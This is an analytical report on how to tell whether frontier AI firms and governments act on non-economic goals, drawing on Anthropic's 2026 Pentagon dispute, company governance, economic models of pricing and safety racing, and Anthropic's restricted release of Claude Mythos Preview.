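# Non-economic objectives in frontier AI decisions: compute, model release and safety spending by firms and states

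## What a non-economic objective is and how one could be detected

A non-economic objective is a goal that a firm or government pursues at an expected cost to its own profit or national income. National security is the most common example, but political autonomy or a company's stated mission can also be one. Market-based models of the AI industry exclude such goals by design and predict choices only from prices, costs, competition and profit. Their accuracy depends on how often decision-makers accept lower profit or national income to pursue other goals.

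A dispute from February 2026 shows the difficulty. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) insisted that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked on the department's classified networks and wanted to keep its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to drop Anthropic and label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused the terms, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached a deal for classified work.

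Anthropic and OpenAI professed nearly the same values but made opposite decisions about working with the Department of War. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) called OpenAI's conditions "functionally identical" to Anthropic's. That looks too strong, since the contract language OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out independent control of weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. The two decisions don't settle what either firm wanted, so they don't establish that Anthropic gave up revenue for its principles or that OpenAI acted for money.

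### Firms, compute, release and safety spending

Frontier firms train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. To build and run one, a firm needs compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity, which is its main cost. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by the autumn of 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, while taking in about $17 billion a quarter.

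Once a firm has trained a model, it has to decide who can use it. It can sell access to anyone, offer the model only to selected users for a time or indefinitely (restricted release), or publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model (open weights). Safety spending is the money, staff and compute used to find and reduce the harm a model might do. Delaying a release also costs the firm money, because it makes some sales later and loses others, but this cost does not appear in its budget.

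### When a refusal pays for itself

Suppose a firm turns down a sale that would bring $300 million in profit. This contradicts the short-run profit account, which predicts that a firm chooses whatever earns the most over the next few quarters.

Under the long-run value account, fewer sacrifices of immediate profit count as non-economic. The firm maximises the discounted value of all its future profits, counting a dollar next year as worth somewhat less than a dollar today and including expected gains and losses from reputation, liability, regulation and disasters. In an invented example, the refusal forgoes $300 million but earns enough trust to bring in an extra $40 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, that trust is worth $400 million, so refusing was more profitable. If the trust brings in only $20 million a year, it is worth $200 million, and the firm has given up $100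 million. Only that $100 million would be evidence of a non-economic objective, and only if the firm foresaw the loss, because a firm that pursues nothing but profit can lose as much by misjudging its market.

In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he offered this as an example of acting against the company's "short-term interest". If he is right, short-run profit doesn't explain the decision, but long-run profit still could, because a company that hopes to sell to American agencies and banks may do better without such customers.

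Safety spending can pay in the same way. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a significant incident involving any frontier AI, even a rival's, could hurt Anthropic's business by causing public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". A company that believes this has a financial reason to spend on safety and to want its competitors to do the same.

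Economists faced the same problem in studying corporate social responsibility (CSR). Stavins (2008), in *CSR through an Economic Lens*, uses the legal scholar Einer Elhauge's definition of CSR as "sacrificing profits in the social interest". By that standard, a factory that cuts its emissions because the cleaner process is cheaper does not qualify. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three kinds of behaviour that are called CSR. First, managers may simply take a longer view, which is the long-run value account. Second, a firm may do good on behalf of its stakeholders. Profit need not fall if customers pay higher prices or staff accept lower wages in return, but if investors knowingly accept a lower return, the firm has a non-economic objective that its owners have approved. Third, insiders may spend the company's money on causes of their own.

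This report needs a broader definition than Elhauge's in one respect, because a non-economic objective doesn't have to be admirable. A founder who willingly loses money to beat a hated rival has one too.

### Objectives and constraints

A government order changes a firm's options without changing its objectives. An export control, for example, is a government rule that prohibits supplying goods, software or services to foreigners, or requires a license to do so. A chip maker that stops shipping to China under such a rule loses sales but may still be choosing the most profitable legal option, in which case any non-economic objective is the government's.

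Threats have the same effect. The Department of War had also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US president compel companies to serve national defence. If Amodei had given way, nobody could have inferred that he had changed his mind about surveillance.

Some cases are hard to classify. Companies lobby for rules as well as obeying them. For example, Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for strong export controls on chips, and those controls also slow its Chinese competitors. Companies can also bind themselves. When founders write a public purpose into a charter, later directors who turn down a lucrative deal may only be following the charter, in which case the non-economic objective was the founders' rather than theirs.

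A state's objective is economic if it aims to raise national income, and a subsidy alone is weak evidence of any other aim. Firms do too little basic research because they cannot charge everyone who learns from it, so a government that funds more can make the country richer. Economists call this correcting a market failure, and the motive is economic even though no private investor would have spent the money.

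Security is harder to classify as an economic or non-economic objective because insecurity also reduces income. A country that rents all its AI compute from abroad might estimate a 5% chance each year of losing access, at a cost of $100 billion. Its expected loss is then $5 billion a year. If domestic data centres would remove the risk entirely, paying up to $5 billion a year for them is insurance. A government that pays $8 billion seems to be spending the other $3 billion on something else, perhaps autonomy or prestige. But it may only be cautious about money, since cautious homeowners pay more than their expected loss for insurance, and their reasons are purely financial. In practice, nobody knows whether the true risk is closer to 1% or 20%.

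### Who controls the main firms

Shareholders with enough votes can remove directors who sacrifice profit, but in late 2026 the outside shareholders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not have enough votes to do so.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's entire board, as the scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg explain in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's profits. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share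 Rights* (2026). OpenAI has taken a first step towards selling shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported a confidential filing in June, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest expected date for an OpenAI listing.

Anthropic listed first, on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It too is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit ...". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven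 co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), but their shares carry no general vote.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) slightly overstates its complaint that public shareholders will have "zero voice", since they have votes but cannot win with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

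These legal forms may prove little about a company's objectives. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, describes public benefit status as permission to consider something besides shareholders' profit. When the hosts of the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) asked her what such an aspiration means, she answered, "It's good PR." Anthropic wrote similarly in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh effects on outsiders, and that it added the trust because latitude was not enough. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company has also warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Giving up near-term value is still compatible with maximising profit over a longer period.

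Eldar and Ørberg give the legal form more weight. They argue that OpenAI can present a defence contract as income for a charitable parent, while Anthropic's safety mission leaves it less room to do so. Their explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to one dispute after the fact, and OpenAI claims to have the same red lines, which weakens the contrast.

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are ordinary listed corporations without a charter purpose of this kind. Their founders hold shares with ten votes each, which give Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority of the votes at Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta. These founders can pursue a favourite goal for years against the wishes of the other owners, though they bear part of the cost because much of their own wealth is in the shares.

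The leading Chinese developers are mostly private companies as well. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong. The state has other ways to influence them. Regulators vet chatbots before public launch, Communist Party committees operate inside large companies, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. A company's objectives are especially hard to distinguish from its constraints here, because it may follow an official wish that nobody has written down.

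### Four questions for every case

Stavins, Reinhardt and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, asked whether firms may sacrifice profits under the law, whether they can keep it up against competitors, whether they do it, and whether they should. Decisions about AI bear mostly on whether they do it. To find out, one can put the same questions to each case:

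1. What would a profit-seeking actor have done, on the short-run account and on the long-run account?
2. What did the actor do?
3. What did it cost, after subtracting whatever the actor got in return?
4. Which profit-based explanations remain?

Anthropic's decision to stop selling to Chinese-linked firms shows why a non-economic objective is hard to detect. Continuing to sell would have served short-run profit, but the best choice for long-run profit depended on what the company expected to gain elsewhere. The only estimate of the cost is Amodei's own, a gross figure for an unspecified period. How large the loss was relative to revenue also depends on when it occurred. The Los Angeles Times gives Anthropic's revenue as $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a loss of $300 million would equal a quarter of the earlier sum and under 2% of the later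 one. At least two profit-based explanations also remain, which are gaining goodwill in Washington and keeping a strong tool away from competitors.

Punishment also counts as a cost, and the two sides may disagree about its size. The Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. If he is right, his refusal cost Anthropic less than it would have under a broader label.

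The last question often has no clean answer because two different motives can lead to the same behaviour, a problem economists call observational equivalence. For example, a car mechanic who tells a regular customer that her brakes are good for another year may be honest, or he may expect her trust to bring him a decade of business. Either way, he gives the same advice and loses the same sale. His advice to a stranger on holiday, who will never return or leave a review, is a better test of his honesty.

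OpenAI's early history has the same ambiguity. Chan Loui recounts that co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and that nine accepted because they cared about how AI would develop and liked the idea of a company that put the common good first. The mission saved the company money on wages, so a shrewd founder would have announced it even if he didn't believe in it, just as a sincere one would.

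Mission and profit motives lead to different decisions only when keeping to the mission costs more than it brings in. The economist Luigi Zingales said on the same podcast that nonprofit control gets in the way of making money only when it stops investors from doing something very profitable and bad for humankind. Those are the decisions to look for, and they are more informative when the actor expected no publicity or kept to its position as the expected losses grew. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon meets the second condition, because Amodei held out under explicit threats, but not the first, because he announced the refusal publicly, where customers and potential recruits would see it.

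## What models of profit-seeking firms predict

Economists have modelled how a firm would price an AI service, pace its development and release a finished model to maximise profit. In several of these analyses, a firm that seeks only profit still charges low prices, slows its research or holds a model back.

### Pricing

A firm with market power can raise its price without losing all its customers. Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics, gives the price at which such a firm earns the most:

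(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price. MC is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of serving one more request, which for an AI firm is mostly compute. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a request costs $1 to serve and ε is 2. The most profitable price is then $2. If the firm raised the price by 1%, it would earn two cents more on each remaining sale but lose 2% of its sales, each of which had earned $1 of profit, so the gain and the loss would cancel out.

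Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, asked what a firm should charge if it also cares about society. They replace the 1 in Lerner's rule with a number M:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε, where M = 1 − μ + μG + λD

G and D are shorthand here for two sums over households. Each term in M stands for one motive:

- The 1 is the profit motive. If the firm has no other, M equals 1 and Lerner's rule returns.
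- The −μ is the wish to widen access. μ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to households' welfare. A lower price brings in customers who value the service at more than it costs to provide, so this term pulls the price towards marginal cost.
- μG reflects who loses wages to the AI. It is positive if the AI competes mainly with poorer workers, which is a reason to charge more and sell less, and negative if it competes mainly with richer ones.
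- λD is the wish to avoid disrupting the labour market, with λ as its weight. It always pushes the price up, and it does so most for low-paid jobs, where losing a given sum means losing a larger share of income.

With ε = 2 and a marginal cost of $1, a profit-maximising firm charges $2, a firm with M = 0.6 charges about $1.43, and a firm with M = 1.2 charges $2.50. A socially minded firm can therefore charge less or more than one that maximises profit. If ε is 2 at every price, the firm charging $1.43 sells 96% more than the profit-maximiser, but its other objectives cost it 16% of the maximum profit. The firm charging $2.50 sells 36% less, and its other objectives cost it 4%.

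Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 US occupations. For each occupation, they assumed that a single firm had an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a human, and they calculated the firm's markup over marginal cost. Where the firm valued welfare, they assumed it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the whole economy.

| What the firm values | Markup at launch | Markup after a century |
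|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | about 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total economic value | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | higher than with profit alone, above all for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, welfare and stable wages | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |

The profit-only firm's markup grows because workers gradually leave the occupation and stop competing with the AI. Concern for wages also fades as they leave, since fewer people are left to protect. Concern for the poor hardly changes prices. Low-paid workers often live in households that are not poor (the average American cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income), so keeping an AI cashier expensive is a poorly targeted way to help the poor.

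Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should mostly refrain from using its market power, except perhaps in the very short run, and they argue against taxing AI to protect workers. The argument against taxes might suit an AI company, and Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses on its title page. The pricing advice is less convenient, because following it means giving up about half the markup. Two assumptions limit how well the formula applies to frontier firms. Lehr and Restrepo leave out existential risk, so M includes no reason to hold back a dangerous model, and their main results assume a monopoly. When they add competitors, prices fall towards cost whatever the firms want, and a wish to widen access makes less difference.

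An outsider could work out M from a firm's prices only by also knowing ε and MC. A price of $1.43 at a marginal cost of $1 implies M = 0.6 if ε is 2, but if ε is 3.33, a pure profit-maximiser would charge the same price. The available estimates of ε don't help much. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one for large language models. Under Lerner's rule, a monopolist facing an ε of 1.1 would charge eleven times its marginal cost, so almost any lower price would look like a decision to give up profit. More likely, firms charge less because customers have more time to switch in the long run and because firms want to win them early.

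*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit, because they charge developers a flat rate per token (a short piece of text), without subscriptions or volume discounts. A firm maximizing its long-run value could do this without any concern for anybody's welfare. Lehr and Restrepo note that a firm might protect wages simply to avoid public discontent, so high prices are just as ambiguous. Pricing is probably among the least useful of frontier firms' decisions for detecting a non-economic objective.

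### Racing on safety

A firm that slows down to make its model safer may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) gives the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum k and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team that chooses more safety is less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

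A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams have chosen the same s. If one team trims its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/k. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains xse/k. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster, which costs it x/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

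s = k/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With k = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose safety s = 0.5 and accept a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and accept an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the five teams choose s = 0.4 and the risk drops to 60%.

If both teams chose full safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in equilibrium. But a team that chose full safety alone would usually lose. The model predicts too little safety even from people who want to avoid a disaster, so a firm's weak safety record doesn't show that its leaders are indifferent to the danger.

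For a profit-seeking firm, e is only the money it loses when a rival takes the market, but a founder who hates that rival also counts the personal displeasure of seeing it win. The firm and the founder cut safety by the same amount if their e is the same.

A pledge to share the winnings would reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If two firms know each other's capability, with k = 1 and e = 1, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents, the paper's formulas imply that a pledge by both to donate half the prize raises the chance of a safe outcome from 33% to 51% and each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28.

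However, the result depends on the 60 cents. If a firm places no value on the donations, the same formulas give no gain in safety, and the firm loses half the prize. A pure profit-maximiser would therefore refuse to pledge unless the causes benefited it. A binding pledge of this kind is therefore fairly good evidence of a non-economic objective, though weaker evidence if the firm thinks a windfall is very unlikely and wants the publicity now.

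### When profit-seeking firms slow down

In the Armstrong race, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real firms watch and respond to each other for years, which can make restraint profitable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government telling them to. They wrote in September 2026, after Amodei had called for "pacing the frontier" and the heads of several rival companies had voiced support.

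At every moment each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. The rest of the model has three parts:

1. **The safety threshold** is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change.
2. **The disaster hazard** is zero as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that may grow with the distance, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
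3. **Flow profits** are what a firm earns at each moment. They grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance together.

Development itself costs nothing in the model, and a firm ignores harm to anyone else, so its only reason to slow down is the danger to its own profits.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They can race, or they can pace, which means advancing at speed g and staying exactly on the threshold. Let the discount rate r be 0.25 a year, α − β be 0.2 and g be 0.5. Pacing firms' profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year with no danger, so each firm is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67 times its current annual profit. Racing firms' profits grow at 0.2 a year, but each firm also has to discount for the hazard h. Assume that h is the same at any distance above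 the threshold. Each racing firm is then worth 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + h) times its current profit:

- At h = 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year, racing is worth 10 and beats pacing.
- At h = 0.15, or roughly 14% a year, racing is worth 5 and pacing beats it.

The two are equal at h = 0.1. This comparison shows what the firms would choose if they could decide together. But each firm decides for itself, so Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. They find two cutoffs for the hazard. The lower is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 here, the same as the break-even point in the joint comparison. The upper is (1 − g)α, which is 0.2 with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. It can't be derived from the joint comparison, because it depends on α itself and not just on α − β.

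**When h is below 0.1, racing is the only outcome.** A firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. Joint racing is worth more than pacing, so no agreement to pace will hold.

When h is from 0.1 to 0.2, pacing and racing are both equilibria. At h = 0.15, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if its rival is certain to. A firm that slowed down alone would be safe only briefly, until the rival passed the threshold, and it would fall behind.

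When h is above 0.2, pacing is the only equilibrium, because even that short period of safety is now worth the lost ground.

(If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

Pacing can also require the leading firm to give up its lead. If one firm is ahead when it reaches the threshold, it advances only as fast as the threshold does while its rival races to catch up, and then the two advance together. In the model, this maximises the leader's profit, though it would look like a sacrifice to an observer. But if safety has fallen very far behind, the leader does better by racing on, because waiting would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime.

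Patient firms are more careful if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because they give more weight to the larger dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate drops out of both cutoffs, so being more patient doesn't make a firm switch from racing to pacing.

Market-based models are hard to test in the middle region. Two firms with the same costs, the same beliefs and no motive but profit may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, so neither outcome is evidence against the profit motive. Nobody has measured the hazard either, and two executives who care only about money would act differently if one thought it was 5% a year and the other thought it was 25%.

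### Hidden leads

Firms use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead a competitor is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it, and assume that only deployed models earn profits, create danger or become visible. A firm that has promised to pace can then race unseen for a period L. When its rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for as long as no disaster happens.

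In the middle region, pacing is therefore sustainable only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above, their condition gives a maximum of about four years at h = 0.15 and about eight months at h = 0.11. The maximum is shorter at h = 0.11 because pacing is then only slightly better than racing, so a small hidden lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Pacing is unsustainable at any lag below the lower cutoff and sustainable at every lag above the upper one.

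A firm may therefore profit from letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, could tell rivals that nobody is secretly racing. A company that invites one in may be sincere about safety, or it may want to reassure its competitors so that they don't speed up.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their race, two teams with k = 1 and e = 1 face a 50% risk of disaster when they know nothing about capabilities and 67% when they know everything, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how hard they need to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can also use it to respond to cheating, and fear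 of that response deters cheating. Competition between frontier firms goes on for years, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, although a firm that expected one final breakthrough to decide everything would be closer to Armstrong's.

It also matters whether a firm that stops can start again. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is irreversible. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

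### What one firm's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much faster firms develop AI when they compete than when they coordinate. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to devote the same share of compute to research, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

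Gan attributes the difference to two forces. Each lab wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Removing the competition for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe, even if the labs still ignore the danger they pose to each other. That result assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, removing the competition closes 69% of the gap.

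These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would devote half their compute to research, as the scenario assumes. The calibration can't show that the labs hurry for commercial reasons, because a contest strength chosen to match the assumed speed would also include the effect of any other motive, such as a founder's wish for the glory of being first.

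Gan's more useful result for judging individual firms is that one lab's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. When one lab cuts its research to the coordinated level, its rivals slow down too, but not to that level, and the careful lab loses ground to them.

Profit is thus a weaker explanation for a firm that slows down alone, expecting nobody to follow, than for one that slows down as part of a mutual arrangement. But the two cases can look alike at first, because a pacing equilibrium may also begin with a leader slowing down before its rival does. The pause itself would distinguish them less well than evidence of what the firm expected its rivals to do and whether it stayed slow after they failed to follow.

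### Releasing a finished model

With a finished model, the firm has to weigh the profit from releasing it against the harm that users might do with it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a private laboratory's payoff as

π − χJ

where π is the profit from a given way of releasing the model and J is the resulting harm, discounted over time. The Greek letter χ (chi) is the internalised share of harm, meaning the fraction of the harm done to others that the firm counts as its own loss. At χ = 0 the firm ignores the harm, and at χ = 1 it treats every dollar of damage as a dollar out of its own pocket. Commey states this payoff mainly as a contrast, since most of the paper asks which of four release policies would be best for society.

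Suppose that delaying a release by some months would cost the firm $400 million in profit and avert $2 billion of harm, perhaps because banks and hospitals would have time to repair their software. (Landolt and colleagues, whom Commey cites, have a separate model of such defender-first timing.) Society would be $1.6 billion better off with the delay. The firm counts only χ × $2 billion of the benefit, so it delays if

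χ × $2 billion > $400 million, or χ > 0.2

A firm with χ = 0.1 values the benefit of waiting at $200 million and releases at once, while a firm with χ = 0.25 values it at $500 million and waits.

We can't tell from the decision where the 0.25 came from. It could reflect liability, if the firm expected victims to recover a quarter of their losses in court. It could reflect reputation, if the firm expected each dollar of harm to drive away customers worth 25 cents in profit. Or it could reflect values, if the directors would pay 25 cents to spare a stranger a dollar of harm even when nobody would find out. Liability and reputation are part of the long-run value account. Of the three, only values are a non-economic objective.

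Most firms probably have a mixture of reasons to wait. If liability contributes 0.10, reputation 0.10 and values 0.05, the total is 0.25 and the firm waits. Its directors can truthfully say that they acted on their values, because without them the total would have been exactly 0.2 and the firm would have been indifferent between waiting and releasing the model. A lawyer could just as truthfully say that the firm acted on the law, because without liability the total would have been 0.15 and the firm would have released the model.

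The other terms are uncertain too. J is the harm the firm believes it would cause, and firms may differ in what they believe. If its staff thought the delay would avert $5 billion of harm, a χ of just over 0.08 would be enough to justify it. A cautious firm may therefore expect more harm than its competitors do without caring more about others.

Holding a model back may also cost less than $400 million, or nothing. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue, data about how people use the model, and power over the companies that build on it. The firm keeps these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so one with χ = 0 might restrict access anyway. Such a firm might also publish a model openly, because doing so can set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product, while the harm from misuse falls on people whom the firm will never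 compensate.

Evidence about the source of χ has to come from situations in which one source changes and the others stay put:

| Situation | Restraint based on liability | Restraint based on reputation | Restraint based on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law shields the firm from lawsuits | weakens | stays | stays |
| Nobody could trace the harm to the firm | weakens | weakens | stays |
| The harm far exceeds what the firm is worth | reaches a ceiling | reaches a ceiling | has no such ceiling |
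| New leaders take over and the law and market stay the same | stays | stays | may change |

The cleanest test would be whether a firm holds back when harm could not be traced to it, but outsiders rarely learn of such restraint unless a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee reveals it later. Changes in the law are easier to observe. If several firms started releasing models sooner just after a liability shield took effect, then the threat of lawsuits had been a large part of what held them back. But a legislature might pass such a shield because the public had grown less worried, which would also reduce the risk to firms' reputations.

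Shareholders can't lose more than the whole company, so outsiders can use public information to test whether profit explains a safety decision. For a firm worth $2 trillion, removing a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it is worth about $20 billion to its owners, however many other people the catastrophe would hurt. If the firm gave up $50 billion of profit to remove that risk, and got nothing else in return, neither liability nor reputation could explain the other $30 billion. The result depends on the probability the directors had in mind. At 3%, removing the risk would be worth about $60 billion to the owners, and the same $50 billion would be a sound investment. An estimate the directors wrote down before the decision would be much better evidence than one they gave afterwards.

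## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It could therefore help defenders repair their systems or attackers break in. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defensive work and sold nothing comparable to the public until June. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

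### From February to June

In a post on X on 21 October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the post in full. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions, including the Mythos delay, that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

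Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access. The programme had eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

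Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the model from everyone else. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It also lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

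Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview* dates the model's successor, Mythos 5, to 9 June, and Anthropic again limited access to vetted organisations. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public the same month, but *AI #173* recounts that a US export-control order soon shut down both models. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology.

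The delay was probably shorter than the roughly four months that Amodei's dates imply. Developers normally test a new model for some weeks before selling it, so Anthropic might not have launched this one in February whatever its motives. Nine weeks passed between 7 April, when Anthropic had a working model and chose not to sell it, and 9 June.

### What the delay cost

Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", but he gave no figure. Anthropic's published revenue allows a rough estimate. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that its revenue grew by 145% from the first quarter to the second. That implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. At the second quarter's average rate, Anthropic took in about $8 billion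 every nine weeks.

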